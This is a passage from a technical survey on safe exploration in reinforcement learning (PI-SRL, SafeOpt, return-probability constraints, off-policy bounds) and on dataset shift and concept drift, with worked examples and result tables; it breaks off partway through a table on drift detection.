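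### Distance from familiar states

García and Fernández wanted a learner that improves on a safe but mediocre controller, which they called the baseline. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, stores states with the action to take in each. A new state counts as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. The baseline takes over in unknown states, so no one has to list the dangerous states beforehand.

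In the first phase, the algorithm copies the baseline and adds a stored case only when it meets an unknown state. For the helicopter, a copy made by simply recording everything the baseline did still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases, because small errors took it into states that the baseline had never visited. In the second phase, the algorithm adds random noise to its actions in known states, and the size of the noise sets the level of risk. It keeps a changed action if the result is better than expected and the whole episode scores close to the best so far.

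García and Fernández ran the algorithm ten times on the competition's helicopter task, for 5,000 episodes each time. The averages below are their totals divided by the number of episodes.

| Controller | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −78,036 | none |
| PI-SRL, medium noise | −36,020 | none |
| PI-SRL, high noise | −15,140 | few |
| 2009 competition winner | −14,260 | many more, all early in training |

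With medium noise, the learner more than halved the baseline's losses without crashing, but the rest of the improvement required crashes. García and Fernández described the crash-free performance as weak, though it is the most encouraging result in the paper for anyone flying a real helicopter.

The trade-off was harsher in a simulated parking task. The noise level that gave the highest total reward also led to an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, as the learner found a shorter path on the other side of an obstacle. With a hundredth of that noise there were no collisions, but the learner hardly improved on the baseline. The algorithm also learned to balance a pole on a cart and to run a simulated company with ten decisions in each period. In the company task, moderate noise caused no bankruptcies, while higher noise brought larger profits and a few bankruptcies.

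García and Fernández also tested Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which estimates the probability of reaching an error state. On the helicopter task, it needed about 3,000 episodes, with many crashes, before its risk estimates became useful. In the company task, bankruptcies were too rare for it to learn the risk. Using distance from familiar states to measure risk avoids this problem because it needs no examples of failure, but it is a crude measure of danger, since an unfamiliar state may be harmless and a familiar one may be close to an error state.

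Familiar states can also become unsafe when conditions change. García and Fernández tripled the random steering noise in the car-parking task, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3, and turned off exploration. Under the copied policy, which had caused no collisions before the change, the car hit the wall repeatedly.

### Being able to get back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel based safety on ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, so the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. Most algorithms with proven exploration guarantees assume ergodicity. R-max, for example, gives a large bonus for actions whose effects are poorly known, which is reasonable only if the learner can always return and try something else. But a helicopter cannot recover from a crash on its own, and a rover may be unable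 to climb out of a crater.

Since no policy can rule out bad luck entirely, Moldovan and Abbeel required a high probability of return. Let $\beta$ be the learner's belief about the environment, expressed as a probability distribution over possible transition models $P$. The learner leaves home with an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time $T$ someone recalls it. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

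$$E_{P \sim \beta}\, E_{\pi_o}\bigl[\Pr(\text{reach home from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\bigr] \ge \delta.$$

The return policy must be the same for every model the learner considers possible. Suppose the way home is either the upper or the lower path, with equal probability, and the wrong path is a trap. A way home exists in both cases, but a learner that doesn't know which path is safe has only an even chance of getting back.

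Planning with the average model is also a mistake. Suppose a rover can drop down a ledge, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the ledge is low enough to climb back up. In the average model, each attempt to climb has an 80 per cent chance of success, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or none does, so the chance of return is only 80 per cent. The rectangular sets of robust MDPs cannot represent this kind of persistent uncertainty.

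Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They therefore replaced the true probability of return with a lower bound that is easier to compute. The bound uses the average model $\bar p$ but charges a penalty for uncertainty at every step,

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\bigl[\min\bigl(0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr],$$

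which is zero if the learner is sure of the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. At the ledge the penalty is $-2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ for each attempt. If $v$ is the bound on the probability of return, then $v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v$, which gives $v = 0.6$. The bound overstates the chance of being stranded by a factor of two, so a rover with a required safety level of 0.7 would refuse a move that meets the requirement.

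The algorithm then solves two problems. The first is an ordinary MDP, which gives the best return policy and a bound $v(s)$ for every state. The second is a constrained MDP, in which the learner maximizes its reward and exploration bonus subject to

$$E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr] \ge \delta,$$

with the expectation taken in the average model. Here $1-\gamma$ is the chance of a recall at each step. Moldovan and Abbeel cited Altman's book and solved the problem with his linear program over visits. The solutions usually randomized, as the theory predicts, and this sometimes made the explorer wander about aimlessly. Whenever the program proposed several actions, they therefore took the one with the best safety value. After each step the learner updates its belief and plans again, so a move that looked unsafe can become acceptable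 once it has seen more of the terrain.

Their main test simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, which covered 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre and was divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured progress by how much the rover reduced entropy, or uncertainty about the heights.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
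|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The explorer without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than any of the cautious ones. A constraint of 0.98 based on the average model did as badly. Safety helped exploration in this test, whereas in this literature it usually reduces reward. There was still a trade-off among the cautious explorers, and the best result came at a level that allows a 30 per cent chance of losing the rover.

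The test used real terrain but treated slope as the only hazard. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009, and a height map would not have shown the danger. To cover such a case, the designer would have to model the soil and give the rover a way to observe it before driving onto it.

### Enlarging a safe set

A doctor who adjusts a therapy can stay close to settings that the patient already tolerates and move outwards from there. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this into an algorithm, SafeOpt. It searches for the setting $x$ with the highest value of an unknown function $f(x)$, and must never try one whose value is below a threshold $h$. The user supplies at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast $f$ can change. If measurements show that $f(x)$ is at least $\ell(x)$, then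 a setting $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$ is safe whenever

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Suppose the minimum safe score is 5, the score changes by at most 10 per unit of the setting, and a setting of 1.0 scores at least 8. Every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is then safe. If a test shows that 1.3 scores at least 9, the safe range extends to 1.7. SafeOpt gets its lower bounds on scores from a Gaussian process and always tests the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. A rule that always tested the most promising safe setting sometimes failed to reach better ones, because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have shown the better ones to be safe.

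Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually finds nearly the best setting that it can reach safely. Neither SafeOpt nor any other method that must certify each step as safe in this way can cross an unsafe gap to a better region.

SafeOpt was tested on random functions, film ratings and recordings of muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries. It almost never chose an option that fell below the safety threshold, while a standard algorithm soon did. On one user's film ratings, the standard algorithm suggested a film the user disliked on its fourth try. The spinal test replayed data from 351 earlier stimulations and used the same kind of data to fit the model, so it does not show how SafeOpt would perform on a new animal.

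Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, ran the first test on a real robot. They tuned two numbers that determine how strongly a small commercial quadrotor's position controller reacts to its distance from the target and to its speed. The algorithm started from a stable but sluggish controller and could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two numbers, including some that would certainly cause a crash. In each trial the quadrotor had to move one metre within five seconds. After 30 trials the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without testing any combination that fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which favours the combinations with the greatest uncertainty, would have started with one that makes the quadrotor unstable.

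The experiment used a version of SafeOpt that the proof does not cover. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose in practice, and accepted a setting if the predicted performance minus two standard deviations was above the threshold. For 30 trials and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the theorem requires a margin of at least 280 standard deviations if the term for the complexity of the function is 1. With margins that wide, the algorithm would hardly have left its starting point. The clean record therefore supports the practical method on this quadrotor, with smoothness assumptions that the engineers chose by hand, but provides little evidence about the theorem.

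SafeOpt treats each trial as independent, so it needs no guarantee that the robot can return from where a trial ended. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) added that requirement in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm certifies a new state only if it is safe with high probability, the robot can reach it through safe states, and the robot can return from it. They proved that the algorithm explores everything it can safely reach, and demonstrated it with a simulated rover on digital terrain maps. The proof assumes that the robot's moves are deterministic, which makes it much easier to guarantee a way back than in Moldovan and Abbeel's setting.

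### Learning within a reachable set

Control engineers combined learning with reachability analysis, which protects the robot at every moment of a trial. In 2011, Gillula and Tomlin had an observing aircraft learn how a target on the ground moves. A reachability computation determined when the aircraft had to stop gathering data and act to keep the target in its camera's view. The guarantee relied on a preset bound on the target's behavior. Like any uncertainty set, such a bound can be too wide or too narrow.

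Akametalu and colleagues (2014) therefore learned the bound from data. A Gaussian process estimated the disturbances in each state, and the program recomputed the safe region as the estimates improved. The program also compared the learned model with new measurements as the system ran. If they disagreed, the safety controller took over earlier, before the system reached the edge of a computed safe region that might be wrong. They tested the method on a simulated cart and pole and on a real quadrotor, which it kept safe in a case where earlier methods failed. Berkenkamp and colleagues pointed out that such methods still need an initial model accurate enough to guarantee stability, while SafeOpt needs only one safe setting.

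### Many states and unlisted hazards

In all the successful experiments, the designer could express the danger as a number that the system could measure, such as humming, slope or distance from a target. In a home or a hospital, nobody can list every way a robot might cause harm. SafeOpt can learn where a known safety measure falls below its threshold, but it cannot detect dangers that the measure leaves out. PI-SRL needs no list of dangers, but it treats any situation far from its stored cases as potentially dangerous, and in a busy home almost every situation would be new.

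The other obstacle is size. SafeOpt has to check a grid of combinations of settings, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of settings, as in reachability analysis. A neural network can have millions of weights, and a small change in them may alter its behaviour a lot in some situations and hardly at all in others. With a Lipschitz constant large enough to cover the worst of these changes, the safe set could barely grow.

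Vignola and colleagues still described a similar divide in 2026. Methods for small, finite state spaces have strong guarantees but scale poorly to continuous problems, and many methods for continuous problems must solve an optimization problem at every step. For larger tasks, they replaced their Gaussian process with ensembles of neural networks. The ensembles worked well in tests, including some from the later benchmark Safety Gym, but the paper's safety proof does not cover them.

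The new AI safety community also helped fund some of this work. Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause went on to combine safe exploration with predictive control, and Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*.

### Testing a policy on old data

A company that already runs one policy may be able to judge a new one without trying it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, used records of the old policy $\mu$ to compute a lower bound on the average return of a new policy $\pi$. They gave each recorded run a weight according to how much more likely its actions would have been under the new policy:

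$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

This is the importance sampling that Tamar and colleagues used for rare events, applied to the policy's choices instead of the simulator's probabilities. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, because its data contain no evidence about actions it never took.

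However, the weights can become enormous. If the new policy chooses an action with probability 0.9 where the old one chose it with probability 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, and multiplying the ratios over 20 such steps gives a weight of about 127,000. For returns between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would then require about 2.4 trillion runs under a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.

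Thomas and colleagues capped the largest weighted returns. A cap can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. With a cap of 100, the same inequality requires about 1.5 million runs, and their inequality can require fewer because it uses the variance in the data. They tested the method on a standard control problem and on a simulator of targeted advertising built from a company's web traffic. In a companion paper of the same year, they used such bounds to decide whether to replace a policy, keeping the chance of adopting a worse one below a level the user sets.

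This approach needs no model of the environment and no list of states, which makes it attractive for web services with millions of recorded visits, but it is much less useful for a robot with a few hundred recorded runs of a thousand steps each. The bound applies only to the average return, so, like a limit on average cost, it does not rule out rare disasters. It also assumes that the process that produced the data stays the same. If visitors' habits change between recording and launch, a policy can pass at 95 per cent confidence and still do worse than the one it replaces.

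## Theory and tests of changing data: covariate shift and concept drift

Changing data can undermine any model that learns from the past, not only a policy tested on old records. Statisticians and machine learning researchers studied the problem mainly for prediction, where a model takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or an email, and predicts a label $y$, such as "slippery floor" or "spam". Most learning theory assumes that the training data and later cases come from the same distribution, so these researchers looked for weaker assumptions about what stays the same.

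### Which part of the distribution changes

Let $p$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ the distribution of the data in use. The probability of an input and a label together factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and the kinds of dataset shift differ in which factor changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
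| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | a camera takes more photographs at night |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms do not change |
| Concept drift | $p(y \mid x)$ | possibly $p(x)$ | a new polish makes floors slippery without changing how they look |

Label shift also changes $p(y \mid x)$, but the change is easy to correct. Suppose a blood test flags 90 per cent of sick people and 5 per cent of healthy ones. If 10 per cent of the people tested are sick, a flagged person has a 67 per cent chance of being sick. If only 1 per cent are sick, the chance is 15 per cent, so a model trained on the first population overestimates the risk in the second. The correction requires no new diagnoses. If the test flags 5.85 per cent of the new population, the proportion of sick people must be $(0.0585 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or 1 per cent.

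Concept drift has no such general remedy. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* gives the example of spam filtering, where users change their minds about which messages they want and spammers keep inventing ways around the filter. The paper calls any change in the environment "concept drift", which is broader than the meaning in the table.

### Weighting the training examples

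Suppose a delivery robot's software predicts from a photograph whether the floor ahead is slippery. Its developers trained it mostly on daytime photographs, but the robot now works mainly at night.

| | Share in training | Share in use | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 30% | 5% | 0.375 |
| Night | 20% | 70% | 25% | 3.5 |

The average error rises from 9 per cent to 19 per cent, although the software is as good as before on each kind of photograph. The developers can calculate the higher figure from the old labelled photographs alone. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss on one example, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Under covariate shift, $q(x,y) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so

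$$E_q[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y) = E_p[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)],$$

with the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. Each daytime photograph counts for 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each night photograph for 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Among 1,000 training photographs, the software makes about 40 errors by day and 50 by night. The weighted total is $40 \times 0.375 + 50 \times 3.5 = 190$, which gives the correct 19 per cent. This is the same importance sampling that researchers used for rare disasters and for testing policies on old data.

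The cost is a less precise estimate, because a few examples carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 1,000 photographs, the effective sample size is $1000^2/2562.5$, or about 390. If only 1 per cent of the training photographs were taken at night, each of those would have a weight of 70, and the effective sample size would fall to about 20. With no night photographs, the method fails completely, because no weight can compensate for missing examples.

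Developers can also use the weights in training by minimizing the weighted loss instead of the ordinary one. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows when this helps. As the sample grows, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is the best weight if no setting of the model's parameters matches the true relation between input and output, while equal weights are best if some setting does.

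A small experiment by Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, shows the difference. The true curve is $y = -x + x^3$, and the model is a straight line. The training inputs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the test inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With unlimited data, the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training inputs and −0.73 for the test inputs, so the ordinary fit slopes the wrong way. Weighting makes the line fit well near 0, where the test inputs are. A model that could represent the cubic curve would learn the same curve from either sample, and weights would only make the fit noisier.

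Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains the second case. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss however often each input occurs.

### Estimating the weights directly

In the robot example, the two proportions are known. For real photographs, we have to estimate $q(x)/p(x)$ from a sample of training inputs and a sample of inputs in use. The obvious method is to estimate both densities and divide one by the other. Huang and colleagues pointed out that where $p(x)$ is small, a small error in estimating it can produce a huge weight, and that the two densities are not needed if we can estimate the ratio directly.

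Their method, kernel mean matching, chooses the weights so that the weighted training inputs have the same average features as the inputs in use. With a single feature, equal to 1 for night photographs and 0 for daytime ones, the averages are 0.2 in training and 0.7 in use. If photographs of the same kind share a weight and the average weight is 1, the weights must again be 3.5 and 0.375. For richer inputs, the method uses a kernel $k(x,x')$, a measure of similarity that implicitly compares a very large number of features. With $m$ training inputs $x_i$ and $m'$ inputs in use $x'_j$, it solves

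$$\min_\beta\ \tfrac12 \beta^\top K \beta - \kappa^\top \beta \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \beta_i \le B,\quad \Bigl|\sum_i \beta_i - m\Bigr| \le m\epsilon,$$

where $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ and $\kappa_i = \frac{m}{m'}\sum_j k(x_i,x'_j)$. A training input gets a large weight if it resembles many inputs in use but few other training inputs. The cap $B$ limits any one example's influence.

Huang and colleagues proved an error bound for the matched averages that shrinks like $\sqrt{B^2/m + 1/m'}$, where $B$ is the largest weight, $m$ is the number of training examples and $m'$ is the number of test examples. The bound does not depend on the number of input variables. If $B$ rises from 3.5 to 70, keeping the same bound takes 400 times as many training examples.

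They then created biased training sets from standard datasets. From a set of 699 breast cancer cases, for example, they kept 80 per cent of the cases with a high value of one feature and 20 per cent of the rest. Kernel mean matching beat unweighted training whichever feature they used, and did at least as well as weights based on the known sampling rates. In a wider comparison of 23 experiments, it had the lowest error in 13 and beat unweighted training in all of them.

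Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, found the method less dependable. Its result depends on the width of the kernel, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and there was no good way to choose that width. Developers usually choose a setting by holding back some labelled data and measuring the error on them. But those data have the same mix of inputs as the training data, so correcting the measurement requires the very weights the developer is trying to choose.

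Sugiyama and colleagues instead wrote $w(x)$ as a sum of simple non-negative functions and chose its parameters by

$$\max_w\ \sum_j \log w(x'_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_i w(x_i) = 1.$$

The objective raises the weights wherever the inputs in use are common, and the constraint stops it from raising them everywhere. In the robot example, maximizing $0.7\log w_{\text{night}} + 0.3\log w_{\text{day}}$ subject to $0.2\,w_{\text{night}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{day}} = 1$ again gives $w_{\text{night}} = 3.5$ and $w_{\text{day}} = 0.375$. The developer can hold back some of the inputs in use and pick the kernel width that scores highest on them. This requires only unlabeled inputs, which are usually plentiful.

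They compared the methods on nine prediction tasks with 100 training examples each. The figures are test errors relative to unweighted training, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 |
| Separate density estimates | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching, three kernel widths | 1.00, 0.98 and 1.20 |
| Sugiyama and colleagues' method | 0.94 |

Estimating the densities separately was worse on average than ignoring the shift, and so was kernel mean matching with a badly chosen width. The best method lowered the error on every task, by 6 per cent on average and 14 per cent at most. These gains are small, considering that the experimenters had created the shift themselves and knew it was covariate shift.

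### What unlabelled data cannot show

Outside such experiments, nobody can confirm from unlabelled data that a shift is covariate shift. Covariate shift requires that $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$, and unlabelled data contain no $y$. They show how $q(x)$ differs from $p(x)$, but they are compatible with any relation between input and label.

Suppose the night cleaners switch to a polish that leaves floors slippery but looks the same in photographs. The software's error rate at night rises from 25 to 60 per cent, which raises its overall error rate to 43.5 per cent. The photographs don't change, so the weights don't either, and the weighted estimate stays at 19 per cent. Any calculation that uses only the old labels and the new photographs gives the same result with either polish.

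A few new labels can expose the problem. If someone tests the floor at 100 randomly chosen places on the robot's rounds, an error rate of 19 per cent would produce about 19 errors, give or take 4, while the new polish would produce about 43. However, a sample this small reliably detects only common errors. If the relation has changed in one photograph in a thousand, 100 checks will probably miss it.

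Huang and colleagues made the assumption explicit and noted that the problem is unsolvable without some restriction on how $p$ and $q$ differ. But their opening example violates the assumption. Women who attend breast screening differ from the general population in age, which is covariate shift. Many have also had a recent test, so they are less likely to have cancer than other women of the same age, and weighting by age does not correct for that.

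They also tested a bias that depended only on the label, by keeping 10 per cent of the benign cases and 90 per cent of the malignant ones. Their method still reduced the error, probably because the features in this collection almost determine the diagnosis, so restoring the right mix of inputs also restores the right mix of labels. Where the features are less informative, correcting for the wrong kind of shift could do more harm.

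### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not assume covariate shift. They studied how much a classifier's error can rise when it is trained on a source domain $S$ and applied to a target domain $T$. A domain is a distribution of inputs together with a labelling rule, and both may differ between $S$ and $T$.

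Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of classifier $h$ in the two domains. Leaving aside sampling error, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d(S,T) + e^*.$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how differently the inputs are distributed in $S$ and $T$, counting only differences that matter to classifiers in $\mathcal H$. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of these classifiers, between how often the two disagree in $S$ and how often they disagree in $T$. The last term, $e^*$, is the lowest value of $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$ that any classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal H$ achieves. It is small if one classifier works well in both domains.

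The proof takes three steps. Let $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ be the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree in the target domain. If $h$ is wrong on some input, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$. The rate of disagreement is at most $\frac12 d(S,T)$ higher in the target domain than in the source, by the definition of the divergence. In the source domain, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

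In the robot example, the source error is 9 per cent. If two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree on exactly the night photographs, they disagree on 20 per cent of the inputs in training and 70 per cent in use, so half the divergence is 50 percentage points. Suppose some classifier has an error rate of 2 per cent in each domain, so $e^*$ is 4 per cent. The bound is then 9 + 50 + 4 = 63 per cent, far above the true error of 19 per cent, so it is useful mainly for showing what the error depends on.

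Developers can estimate the divergence without labels. They mark every training input 0 and every input in use 1, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. With the rule "night means in use", the classifier is wrong on 20 per cent of the training photographs and 30 per cent of those in use. The simpler version of the divergence, which Ben-David and colleagues define first, is then $2(1 - 0.2 - 0.3) = 1$, and half of that is again 50 percentage points. If no classifier in the set can do better than guessing, the inputs have not changed in any way that matters for this set.

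The other term, $e^*$, cannot be estimated without labels from the target domain. When the cleaners change the polish, the photographs and the divergence stay the same, but $e^*$ may rise steeply. The theory therefore still relies on an assumption that nobody can check without those labels, namely that $e^*$ is small.

A few target labels help in training as well as in checking. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email, whose new user has marked a few messages. They minimize $\alpha$ times the error on the new labels plus $1-\alpha$ times the error on the old ones. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\bigl(\frac12 d(S,T) + e^*\bigr)$. A high $\alpha$ reduces this difference but relies more on the few new labels. In classifying reviews as positive or negative, intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better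 than using only the old data, only the new data, or all examples weighted equally.

### Collections of photographs

The shifts in most of these experiments were artificial. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) looked for natural shifts between the photograph collections that computer vision researchers used to train and compare their programs. Most of the collections were meant to represent the same visual world, so a program that recognizes cars in one should recognize them in another.

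Their opening experiment, "Name That Dataset", trained a classifier to tell which of twelve collections a photograph came from. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a divergence in a similar way. With 1,000 training images per collection, the classifier was right 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing, and more data would probably have raised the figure. The classifier did better than chance partly because some collections contain more streets and others more landscapes. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five collections still identified the source 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

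Torralba and Efros then trained standard recognition programs on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The scores below are the average precision for finding images that contain a car. A score of 100 means the program ranked every image with a car above every image without one.

| Trained on | Score on its own test images | Average score on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
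| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The drops partly reflect how hard each collection's own test images are. Caltech-101 is easy, so programs trained on it start with higher scores and can lose more. For finding people, programs trained on PASCAL scored higher on the other collections than on their own, because two of the others were very easy. The average drop is still about half. It was similar for people and somewhat smaller when the task was to locate a person exactly.

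Torralba and Efros named several causes, which correspond to different kinds of shift. Collectors select certain scenes, and photographers tend to take pictures of an object from the same angle (most mugs in an image search had the handle on the right). These habits change the inputs, and weighting can reduce the effect if the rarer views occur at all. Labelers also disagree about categories, so the same thing may be "grass" in one collection and "lawn" in another. This disagreement changes $p(y \mid x)$, which weighting does not correct. The experiment does not separate the causes, so it does not show how much of the drop weighting could have recovered.

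The images without cars also affected the results. When Torralba and Efros pooled these negative examples from all six collections, the scores for locating cars fell by 16 to 20 per cent for programs trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL. The programs had learned to distinguish cars from the other things in their own collection, and they made more mistakes on new backgrounds.

They also estimated how much a training example from one collection is worth in another. For locating cars in PASCAL images, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. Since performance rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data, they calculated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 LabelMe examples. Neural networks came to dominate computer vision over the next four years, but *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still described generalization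 across large collections as an open problem.

### Learning a rule that keeps changing

Other researchers studied learners that receive examples one at a time instead of as a fixed collection. Such a learner predicts each label and then receives the correct one, so it can detect a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which unlabelled data cannot reveal.

*Beyond incremental processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) uses weather as an example. Low air pressure often precedes rain, but for months after a volcanic eruption the usual signs may become unreliable. When a forecast fails, the learner has to decide whether the failure is an ordinary exception or evidence that the relation has changed. It has to tolerate some exceptions to learn a stable rule, but if it dismisses real changes as exceptions, it keeps an outdated one.

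Their program, STAGGER, describes a concept with many simple conditions, such as "the object is red", and keeps two numbers for each. One measures how strongly the condition's presence suggests a positive example, and the other how strongly its absence suggests a negative one. The program multiplies these numbers to get the odds that a new example is positive. After an error, it also tries combinations of conditions. If a combination starts to do worse than it did when the program adopted it, the program drops it and returns to the simpler conditions. In the best-known test, the correct rule changed twice, from "red and squarish" to "small or circular" to "blue or green". Performance fell immediately after each change, but the program then found the new rule each time.

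STAGGER keeps counts of all past evidence, so it takes longer to abandon a long-established rule. Schlimmer and Granger considered this realistic because animals do the same, but it slows adaptation. If a weather sign has been right on 900 days out of 1,000 and then is right only half the time, after another 100 days it will still have been right 86 per cent of the time overall.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, handled concept drift with programs that learn only from a window of recent examples. A short window lets a program adapt quickly but holds too few examples for a stable rule, while a long one holds enough examples but slows adaptation. One of the programs, FLORA2, therefore adjusts the size of its window. It cuts the window by 20 per cent when its accuracy falls or its rules suddenly become more complicated, and then lets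 the window grow until the rules are stable again. A later version stores old rules and checks them when it detects signs of a change, so it doesn't have to relearn them if the drift is seasonal.

Even a program that forgets old examples cannot keep up with a concept that drifts too fast. Widmer and Kubat cite theoretical work by Helmbold and Long on concepts that change slightly at every step. For two common kinds of rule, no algorithm can keep its error below $\varepsilon$ if the drift per step exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of input variables. Halving the acceptable error cuts this limit to a quarter. A rule that switches at random after every example cannot be learned.

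### An alarm based on errors

FLORA2 needs several thresholds that the user has to tune for each task. In 2004 a simpler rule appeared that works with any learning algorithm. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, observed that the error rate of a learner should fall as it sees more examples, unless the relation it is learning changes. After $i$ examples with an error rate of $p_i$, the standard deviation of that rate is

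$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The detector stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It warns when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2 s_{\min}$ and signals drift when $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3 s_{\min}$. It then discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples seen since the warning. If the error rate falls again after a warning, the detector treats the warning as a false alarm.

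Suppose the error rate reaches its lowest point, 10 per cent, at example 1,000, and then the relation changes so that the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Then $s_{\min}$ is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the drift level 0.128. If errors occur at exactly the new rate, the warning comes after 49 more examples and the drift alarm after 104. Over those 104 examples the model makes about 31 errors, compared with about 10 at the old rate. The new model starts with the roughly 55 examples collected between the warning and the alarm.

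The detector compares averages over the whole history, so it reacts more slowly the longer the model has worked well. If the lowest point comes at example 10,000 instead, the same change takes 308 examples to detect. The detector can also miss a small change. If the error rate rises from 10 to only 12 per cent after example 1,000, the overall average eventually passes the warning level but reaches the drift level only through chance fluctuations.

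Gama and colleagues tested the detector on eight artificial data streams in which the correct rule changed every 1,000 examples. The table gives the final error rates (per cent) for four of these streams, without and with the detector.

| Stream | Perceptron | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE1 (labels reverse) | 12.6 → 11.5 | 48.9 → 1.9 | 49.0 → 8.1 |
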